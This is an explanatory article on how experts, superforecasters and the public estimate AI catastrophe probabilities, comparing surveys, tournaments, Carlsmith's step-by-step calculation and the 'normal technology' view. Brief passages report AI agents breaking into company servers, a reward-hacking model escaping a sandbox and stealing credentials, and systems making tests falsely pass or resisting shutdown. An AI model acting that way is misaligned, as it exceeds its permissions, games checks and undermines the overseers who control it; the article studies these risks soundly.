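# Unlikely but very costly outcomes in AI forecasting: how people estimate them and decide about them

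## What is being forecast, and the current figures

Researchers have asked artificial intelligence (AI) specialists, people with strong forecasting records and the general public how likely AI is to cause very large harm, and their answers differ widely. In two of the main surveys since 2022, median estimates of the chance that AI will cause the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 range from about 2% to 12%, and some individual estimates are much lower or higher. People also disagree about what to do with such an estimate. Two people who both accept 2% may draw opposite conclusions from it, one because the chance is small and the other because the loss would be enormous.

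### Probabilities for events that happen once

A probability for a single event expresses how confident a person is. Anyone can test a coin's 50% chance of heads by tossing it again, but nobody can rerun the years from 2026 to 2050. Two common ways to give that confidence a public meaning are bets and track records. Someone who puts an event at 5% should think $5 a fair price for a ticket that pays $100 if the event happens. A forecaster who has given 10% to each of a hundred different events should see about ten of them happen, and forecasters call this agreement calibration. A single outcome cannot show that a 10% forecast was wrong, so checking a forecaster's probabilities requires a long run of outcomes.

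Neither bets nor track records work for human extinction, since nobody would be left to collect the bet or keep the record. The psychologist Philip Tetlock made ordinary forecasts checkable by tying each one to an objective measure and a deadline, and his tournaments identified superforecasters, people with a measured record of unusual accuracy over short periods. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, remarks that setting a deadline and waiting is unsatisfactory when the prediction is that everyone will die. Tetlock's latest project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, works around the problem by having AI systems forecast disasters of increasing size, from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses and may learn something from them about the larger ones.

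Ezra Karger is research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs most of the surveys and tournaments below. In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), he argued for stating such numbers because legislators who debate AI risk already assume that it is large enough to matter, but rarely name the figure they start from. With a published figure, people can say how far their own estimate is from it, and why. He compared this to the surveys in which professional forecasters have given their expectations of inflation since the 1960s. Karger also conceded that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the published figures may be too high or too low.

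### Expected loss

Whether a probability is worth acting on depends on the size of the harm as well. The usual way to combine the two is the expected loss, which multiplies the probability p of each outcome by its harm L and adds up the products:

expected loss = p₁ × L₁ + p₂ × L₂ + … + pₙ × Lₙ

An unlikely event can account for most of an expected loss. Suppose a harbour town has a 50% chance this year of being hit by a storm that would cost $2 million, and a 1% chance of its sea wall collapsing, which would cost $500 million. The storm adds 0.5 × $2 million = $1 million to the expected loss, and the wall adds 0.01 × $500 million = $5 million. The wall therefore accounts for five sixths of the $6 million total.

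The example also shows that the ranking of dangers can depend on small differences in probability. If the true chance of a collapse is 0.1%, the wall adds only $0.5 million to the expected loss, and the storm becomes the larger worry. An engineer who cannot tell 1% from 0.1% therefore cannot say which danger the town should deal with first, and a few decades of records will seldom be enough to tell them apart. Expected loss also treats a certain loss of $5 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $500 million, but a town that could pay the first and would be bankrupted by the second has reason to consider the second worse.

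### Four outcomes that debate runs together

In public arguments, people often use the term P(doom), short for "probability of doom", without defining doom. They use it or a similar term for at least four different outcomes.

The mildest outcome is a major harm event, which the Forecasting Research Institute defined in 2026 as an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion in damage. A catastrophe kills more than 10% of the starting population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. Extinction is the death of all or nearly all humans. The exact threshold varies, and the institute's 2022 tournament set it at a surviving population below 5,000. Existential catastrophe includes extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a lasting loss of control to AI systems, even if most people survive.

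Readers can infer little about one of these outcomes from a low probability for another. Unless it is spread over many decades, an extinction is also a catastrophe, and every catastrophe is also a major harm event, so a worse outcome can't be more probable than a milder one. How much less probable it is remains a matter of judgement, and someone who gives extinction 0.4% may give a major harm event 70%. Existential catastrophe does not fit into this order, because people could lose control of their future without mass death. A forecaster could therefore consistently put catastrophe at 1% and existential catastrophe at 10%.

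Researchers use the word "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Westerman and colleagues questioned 272 experts over three rounds in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. They counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or comparable harm, so a cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify through its financial losses. On current trends, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. The highest figure listed in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) is 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The researchers warned against combining the 24 figures because the categories overlap, according to the study's press release, *International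 AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (GlobeNewswire, 2026).

Some thresholds are lower still. A Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to co-author Stephen Casper, a computer scientist (Harvard Gazette, *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, 2026). His group took these limits from laws on frontier AI, which use them to help define a "critical" incident or risk.

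In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, cited by Hanania in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the median probability given for extinction or extreme disempowerment, taken together, was 10%. A quarter of the researchers answered 1% or below, and another quarter answered 25% or above. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he thinks there is a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, called 10% "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. Harford quotes both men.

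### The figures of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute conducted the most recent large survey, the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, between 19 May and 10 June 2026. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel consists of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy who give forecasts every month. Superforecasters and members of the public answer alongside them.

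The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. If such an event occurs, both experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying 62% by 25% gives the median expert roughly a 16% chance of a major harm event by 2031. That is close to the range in which Saeri and colleagues' experts placed their "catastrophic" outcomes, which suggests that much of the apparent gap between the two surveys comes from the choice of word. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

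The institute asked for forecasts of an AI-caused catastrophe conditional on the pace of AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Given slow progress, the median expert put the probability of a catastrophe at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. Given rapid progress, the figures were 1%, 5% and 10%. The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase, which is correct for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold. Its summary gives these medians only for experts. Superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about a major harm event, but the summary does not show whether they were also more worried about a catastrophe.

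Even the slow-progress figures imply more expected deaths than the major harm event. If each event is the smallest that meets its definition and only deaths are counted, the slow-progress figures give a 1% chance of 800 million deaths, or 8 million expected deaths, while the major harm event has a 62% chance of 50 deaths, or 31 expected deaths.

The two conditional figures can be combined into one by weighting each by the chance of its scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* reports the panel's early results, in which experts put 23% on rapid progress by 2030. If everything short of rapid progress counts as slow, the chance of catastrophe by 2050 is 0.23 × 5% + 0.77 × 1%, or about 1.9%, and by 2100 about 3.8%. These are rough lower figures, since scenarios between slow and rapid progress presumably carry a risk between the two. The 23% is also open to dispute. Critics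 pointed out that the question had asked panellists to predict how the panel would later describe the world, rather than to give a probability, and the institute revised its report.

The panel also estimated how much of all catastrophic risk comes from AI. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, and attributed about two thirds of the total risk to AI. Under slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Forecasters who gave AI a high share wrote that it is becoming so entangled with every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while those who gave it a low share considered the other dangers substantial on their own. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves society less time to adapt, but disagreed about how likely any disaster was to reach the 10% threshold.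 Some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

All these answers predate the incidents that AI companies began to disclose in July 2026, when agents from OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Harvard Gazette reports that over the whole year, AI agents from Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI got into hundreds of systems belonging to American and Australian companies and public bodies. The newer figures in Harford come from the AI systems in Tetlock's project. Those systems put the chance that AI kills around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. Those upper limits are compatible with the panel's medians for 2050 in both scenarios, though forecasts by AI systems are a different kind of evidence from a survey of people.

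### The tournament of 2022

The largest attempt to have the two sides debate the matter was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT. It had 169 participants, of whom 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and related subjects. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, describes four stages in which participants refined their forecasts and their written reasons in teams. The organisers awarded prizes for good reasons, so a participant could gain by persuading the others.

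They used reciprocal scoring to reward forecasts for questions beyond 2030, since nobody could grade a forecast for 2050 or 2100 for decades. Each participant gave a probability and predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who predicted the others' answers most accurately received the highest scores. The method assumes that people who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers are also good at predicting future events. There is some evidence for this in short-range forecasts and very little in long-range ones.

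The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. The median superforecaster gave a 9% chance of catastrophe and a 1% chance of extinction. The two groups' forecasts were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI. The table shows the 2022 and 2026 medians for AI.

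| Group | AI-caused outcome | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel experts, 2026 | Catastrophe, if progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Panel experts, 2026 | Catastrophe, if progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Catastrophe | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
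| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

For 2050 and 2100, the AI experts' 2022 forecasts are close to the panel's figures for rapid progress, and the superforecasters' 2022 forecasts are close to its figures for slow progress. A survey after the tournament allows a partial check of how much the two groups' disagreement comes from different expectations about the speed of AI progress. The institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, arrives by 2070. Superforecasters who answered raised their median probability of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The gap between them shrank from about ninefold to sixfold, so expectations about progress explain part of the disagreement, but most of it remains when both groups assume the same technology.

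The table also can't be used to track a change of opinion over time, because the groups differ. Only about 30 experts answered the AI questions in 2022, and they were willing to spend months on the task. About 42% of the tournament's experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which AI risk is a prominent concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas.

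Participants who scored well on reciprocal scoring, which measures how accurately people predict others' forecasts, were less worried. The median probability of extinction was 0.24% among the top fifth of experts, against 3% among all the AI experts, but that top fifth contained only five people. Superforecasters earned their higher scores by predicting what other superforecasters would say, and Hadshar points out that they are a small social group whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

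Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and rewards for sharing the best arguments. They would find this puzzling if participants had been weighing evidence methodically, but less so if participants were looking to confirm what they already believed and were unlikely ever to be corrected by an embarrassing result. In support, they note that the participants most concerned about AI made particularly extreme forecasts over long periods but not over short ones, and overestimated how worried others were.

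Some participants blamed the format. They recalled waiting more than a week for replies to written comments, and working in teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. A later project makes it unlikely that the format explains the whole result. The institute brought together 22 people in two groups, whose median forecasts for an AI disaster by 2100 were 25% and 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the question. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that by the end the groups largely understood each other's arguments, but their forecasts had still barely converged.

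Results so far have not shown which group to trust either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on the tournament's short-range forecasts did not correlate with beliefs about existential risk. The numbers may also depend on how the organisers ask for them, since the public's estimates of the probability of extinction fell by six orders of magnitude when the question used odds instead of percentages.

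Experts and superforecasters agreed much more about how to divide money than about probabilities. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the main dangers, both groups gave AI the largest share, although the superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as an AI one. The superforecasters in the final survey put nuclear weapons first and AI second when asked how to spend $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on any of these dangers. Someone who thinks AI is neglected at present can consistently give both answers.

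### Four positions

Some researchers, including Hubinger, think an AI catastrophe is not unlikely. Others point out that past technologies changed life gradually without ending it, and they want strong evidence before forecasting a break from that pattern. Some economists and philosophers grant that the probability is small but argue that the loss would be large enough to justify paying to reduce the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, reject using these probabilities in policy because no validated model or method produces them.

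## The view that catastrophe is not unlikely

Several prominent AI researchers do not think an AI catastrophe is unlikely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, take the strongest position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that if companies build superhuman AI with present methods, everyone will die. Soares considers extinction the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. The book's central claim is conditional, so a reader who expects governments to stop anyone from building such a system could accept it and still think extinction unlikely.

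Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction within a decade "not unreasonable". He reasons that people have never before created anything that may soon be smarter than they are. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he listed manipulation, engineered viruses and cyberattacks among the possible means. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that dangerous models able to evade human control are "on the horizon".

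Some researchers give much higher figures. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, without naming a period. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gives 70% within three years if there is neither regulation nor a coordinated slowdown. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano speaks of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

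These numbers cover different periods and conditions, so they can't be averaged. If the risk is constant from year to year, 10% over a decade is about 1% a year, and 70% over three years is about 33% a year. The figures also come from people who chose to speak. Irving gave his in a series of interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research. In the same series, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10% and called that absurdly high. According to a Czech report on the series, SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade acknowledges that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some well-informed people hold this view, but not how common it is.

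### The argument in steps

Yudkowsky and Soares see no reason why AI progress should stop at the human level, and AI may come to speed up its own development. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that internal results had made him more confident that AI could do this.

Greater capability worries these researchers partly because developers cannot reliably choose what a system works towards. Developers train a neural network by adjusting a very large number of numerical settings until its outputs score well, and they cannot simply read the system's goals off those settings. A network rewarded whenever its code passes a set of tests may learn to write working code, or to make the tests report a pass even when the code fails, and developers cannot tell which from the scores alone. The Financial Express describes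 a controlled experiment in which a model trained in an environment where it could exploit flaws in its reward system. During later cyber evaluations, the model broke out of a simulated sandbox and stole credentials to finish its task. Money, computing power and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so a capable system with the wrong goal would tend to acquire them and to prevent people from switching it off.

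Competition makes it more likely that companies will deploy such a system anyway. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, argues that a company may hesitate to slow down because its rivals could continue. Users add to the pressure by handing decisions to AI. David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, told the Los Angeles Times (*Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI. Irving disputes part of this argument, because he thinks companies exaggerate their coordination problem and could stop unilaterally.

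The last step in the argument is that there may be no second attempt. Aircraft engineers learned a lot from crashes, but people cannot correct a mistake in a system that can prevent the correction. Tests on weaker systems help only if stronger systems behave the same way. Hubinger therefore sees no contradiction in saying that today's models pose little risk and that the risk over the next decade exceeds 10%. He adds that researchers do not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making its goals match human intentions).

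Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects that scientific claims must be falsifiable. Her objection is strongest against the last step, because no safe system could refute a prediction about a more capable one, and weaker against the claim about training, which researchers can test on existing models. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, objects that building a deadly virus requires the right parts in the right sequence at the right temperature, and he expects most attempts to fail. That is a good reason to doubt a quick extinction by plague, but a weaker reason to doubt a lasting loss of control, which would not require killing everyone.

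### Carlsmith's calculation

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used this kind of argument to estimate the probability of catastrophe by 2070. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2022), first released in 2021, divides the path to catastrophe into six steps and gives each a probability, assuming that all the earlier steps have happened. The systems he considers can make plans, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power. The restatement in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) includes scientific research, military strategy and persuasion among these tasks.

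| Step | Probability, given the earlier steps | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than flawed ones that are still attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some flawed systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 14% |
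| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%, and in May 2022 he added that his estimate had risen to more than 10%. Small changes to the individual probabilities can produce a revision of that size. For example, raising only the two 40% figures to 56% each would have made the product 10%.

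The more steps there are, the more sensitive the product is to the probabilities assigned to them. Six steps at 80% give 0.8⁶, or 26%, while six steps at 60% give 0.6⁶, or 4.7%. Two people who both think every step is more likely than not can therefore reach estimates that differ more than fivefold. Few people can say whether their confidence in a claim about 2070 is closer to 60% or to 80%, so the product is much less certain than any of its factors appears to be.

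Critics who expect such products to come out too low point out that the steps often share causes. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that every step has an 80% chance or that every step has a 60% chance. Using the average of 70% for each of six steps gives 0.7⁶, or 11.8%. The correct answer is the average of 0.8⁶ (26.2%) and 0.6⁶ (4.7%), which is 15.4%. Multiplying is valid, but the inputs should rise with each completed step, because each is evidence for the more dangerous 80% case. By the sixth step, the right conditional probability is 76%. People who estimate each step separately tend to miss this increase.

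Yudkowsky calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. In a well-known example from August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination and gave him a 50% chance of clearing each, or about 2% overall. Trump won the nomination. His win alone does not refute the forecast, but a candidate who clears the early hurdles has probably shown a strength that helps with the later ones.

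A single chain of steps also leaves out other routes to catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, add harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment to the danger of misaligned systems, and argue that these routes interact. Carlsmith restricted his estimate to power-seeking AI and acknowledged that AI could cause an existential catastrophe in other ways, so his 5% is a lower limit on his total probability of such a catastrophe. If the other routes together had an independent 5% chance of causing one, the total would be 1 − 0.95², or just under 10%.

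The opposite objection is that a detailed story makes each step seem more likely than it is. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in the following year. They asked another group how likely a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break was, and this group gave a higher probability. The combination cannot be more likely, because a break after an invasion is only one way a break can happen. A chain of six steps may have the same effect, since each step prepares the reader for the next, and few people will give a probability of 2% to a step they have just imagined in detail.

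Estimates can change quickly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports polls of an audience at Harvard in March 2026, taken before and after a 13-minute talk by Soares, a longer conversation that included counterarguments, and audience questions. Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median probability of extinction or severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Nine of the 15 who knew little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it. The newcomers may have learned something true or responded to a vivid story or social pressure, and the design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

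Which objection applies depends on the step. Carlsmith's third, fourth and fifth steps all become more likely if training is poor at controlling an AI's goals, so estimating them separately will probably make the product too low. A persuasive story is most dangerous where there is least to observe, as with the permanent loss of human power, of which nobody has seen even a small example. Forecasters can check their estimates by also calculating the probability of a good outcome. If a good outcome requires four things to go right, each with a conditional probability of 80%, its probability is only 41%. If the probabilities of the good and bad outcomes add up to much less or much more than 100%, the choice of steps is determining the answer.

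### What AI researchers answer in surveys

The surveys by AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, are the main evidence that concern extends beyond a few well-known researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the results of the October 2023 survey, whose 2,778 respondents had all published at leading AI venues. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kestin and Soares cite a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered this question. The median was also 5% for a version with a limit of 100 years, and it was 10% for a version about the same outcome caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. In a separate question, respondents divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of high-level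 machine intelligence, and the median share for "extremely bad" effects such as extinction was 5%.

The wording with the highest of these medians covers fewer cases than the general question. Different respondents answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result resembles what Tversky and Kahneman found. Naming a mechanism may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Korzekwa and co-authors report in the journal version that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the wording, gave the outcome at least a 10% chance. Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* consider the framing of the extinction questions biased towards alarm.

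AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The fullest account of the survey's answers about extinction is Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), in the Hungarian business press. The 10% median that Hanania cites comes from this round and is twice the 2023 figure for the general question, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Many people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their minds. Across the three wordings of the extinction question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave at least 10%.

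The response rate to AI Impacts' survey was 15% in 2023, according to its *FAQ* on methods, and about 10% in 2024, when 19,874 invitations brought 2,052 replies. If only 30% of the people who did not reply in 2024 would have given 10% or more, the share among everyone invited would have been about 32% instead of 51%. Korzekwa and co-authors found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in 2023. This is somewhat reassuring, but worried people within each group may still have been more willing to answer. The 2024 survey could also understate the share, because it probably under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list.

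An older poll shows how much the choice of respondents can matter. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) asked four groups in 2012 and 2013 about the long-run effects of AI that could do most human jobs. Of the 549 people asked, 170 replied, and on average they gave existential catastrophe a probability of 18%. The average was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 8% among the most cited AI authors and 6% among members of a Greek professional association. The conference group had the highest response rate and supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Giving the four groups equal weight would have lowered the average to 14%.

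Publishing in machine learning also does not make someone a good judge of its long-run effects. A defender of the 2023 survey, in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, points out that its authors stressed how few respondents had thought at length about the subject. The answers about timing support this caution. In the 2024 round, respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but dated the automation of every occupation to 2098. The surveys are therefore good evidence that many AI researchers do not consider extreme outcomes negligible, but weak evidence that the true probability is near 10%.

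### What follows at 10%

If the risk is near 10%, much of the dispute about small probabilities does not apply to AI. A 10% chance of killing 8.3 billion people is 830 million expected deaths, and people can take that seriously without an unusual theory of tiny chances or of the value of distant generations. Governments and companies routinely pay to avoid much smaller risks of much smaller losses. The exact probability also matters less. A commenter on Hanania's essay argues that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same policy, because either is high enough to justify trying to cut it by several orders of magnitude.

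Accepting such a figure does not settle what to do. Portfolio reports that 72% of respondents to the 2024 survey wanted more research on AI safety. When AI Impacts asked which global pace of AI development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one. People who agree on 10% can disagree about whether a slowdown would reduce the danger or let less careful developers get ahead, and about how much benefit would be lost by delaying.

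## The view that past continuity should set the forecast

Many forecasters start from the past rather than from an argument about how AI works. They ask how often similar events have happened in a set of past cases, called a reference class. This gives them a base rate, which they then adjust for whatever is special about the present case. No new technology has yet caused a catastrophe, so a forecaster who uses new technologies as the reference class starts from a low number and wants a good reason before raising it.

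### Upheavals that did not come

Confident predictions of upheaval have often failed. In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines in that decade killed far fewer. In a study Tetlock published in 2005, formulas that projected recent trends forward also predicted political and economic events better than the experts he followed.

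Forecasts of AI's effects on society have had similar trouble. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that many people expected AI to be used soon to manipulate elections, but this did not happen. They also discuss a 2021 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo about the world of 2026. Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*, made technical predictions that proved "eerily accurate", but he has conceded that his predictions about social effects were, on the whole, wrong even about the direction of change.

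Kokotajlo's essay shows why extrapolation does not always lead to a forecast of continuity. Someone who extends the trend in AI capabilities expects rapid change, while someone who extends the trend in deaths from new technologies expects very little change. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line, which may be why people who disagree about the risk make similar short-term forecasts.

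The famous failed predictions are also a biased sample, because nobody keeps a full list and people remember the embarrassing ones. Predictions of continuity fail too. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of atomic power as "moonshine", twelve years before the bombing of Hiroshima. People also prevented some predicted disasters by acting on the warnings, as when companies repaired their software before the year 2000. The record should make anyone suspicious of a confident date for an upheaval, but it cannot show whether the chance of one is 1% or 5%.

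### Why superforecasters gave low estimates

In the 2022 tournament, the less worried participants pointed out that AI had missed earlier predictions, and some expected that adding data and computing power would stop improving AI without new breakthroughs. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who disagreed with them, recalled that many of the others saw recent progress as the same hype that had led to earlier disappointments. Later evidence has weakened this part of their case the most, since superforecasters underestimated AI progress.

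Other reasons depended less on the pace of progress. The tournament set the threshold for extinction at 5,000 survivors, and one team noted that about two million people live in the Sahara and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no outside contact. Forecasters also argued that an AI system would have little reason to hunt down people who posed no threat to it, and that armed forces would fight back while the system was still trying to secure mines and chip factories. These points help explain why superforecasters considered extinction so much less likely than catastrophe, but they have little bearing on the chance of a lasting loss of control.

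Karger also described a disagreement about how people would behave. Participants with low estimates were more optimistic about aligning AI with human values, and more confident that regulation or collective decisions would keep people from using dangerous systems. Those with high estimates expected people to use the systems more and more as they improved. He cautioned that research staff had condensed these patterns from millions of words of discussion.

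According to Rodriguez and Harris' interview, the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of capabilities, by 2060, and the AI experts expected one by 2046. The two groups differed much more about what would follow. The experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Karger's explanation is that someone can expect the same capabilities and still think that society will adopt them gradually and under regulation.

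This expectation was clearest in the institute's later 22-person project in April and May 2023. Nine of the eleven sceptics were superforecasters, and Karger said they started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. They nevertheless gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains. They also gave a 30% chance that within 1,000 years AI would cause human extinction, or kill at least half of humanity and greatly reduce wellbeing.

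If that 30% were spread evenly over the 1,000 years, the chance by 2100 would be about 2.7%. The sceptics put the chance of an existential catastrophe by then at 0.1%. The two outcomes are not identical, but the gap suggests that the sceptics expected nearly all of the danger to come after 2100, even though they expected powerful AI before then. Their low figure therefore depends on a long period in which powerful AI exists and people keep it in check.

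### AI as normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives the fullest account of why people would have that much time. It compares AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" but still expect it to transform the economy, though over decades, and they think people can remain in control of it without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

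They divide the path from a discovery to its effects into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies build products with it. Individuals and firms then decide whether to adopt the products. Finally, their use spreads through society as organisations rearrange their work and governments change their laws. Every stage takes time, so a sudden improvement in what models can do need not cause a sudden change in how people live.

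Electricity is Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for AI. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central generating station, electric power had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam with electricity until they redesigned their buildings around production lines. They then had to change how they organised, hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see early signs of a similar lag with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it so seldom that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

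Adoption is even slower where mistakes can do serious harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on a list of about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. A sepsis prediction tool that the company Epic sold to hospitals shows why institutions are cautious. It seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, but a prediction is only useful before that happens.

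Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that intelligence alone can remove these delays. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because they had to learn on real roads, where errors can kill. People still need time to test a drug that an AI system designs. Narayanan and Kapoor even expect trained teams of people to keep up with AI at forecasting events such as elections. More calculation keeps finding better moves in chess, but they think that good teams with simple tools already learn most of what can be learned about an election from the available information.

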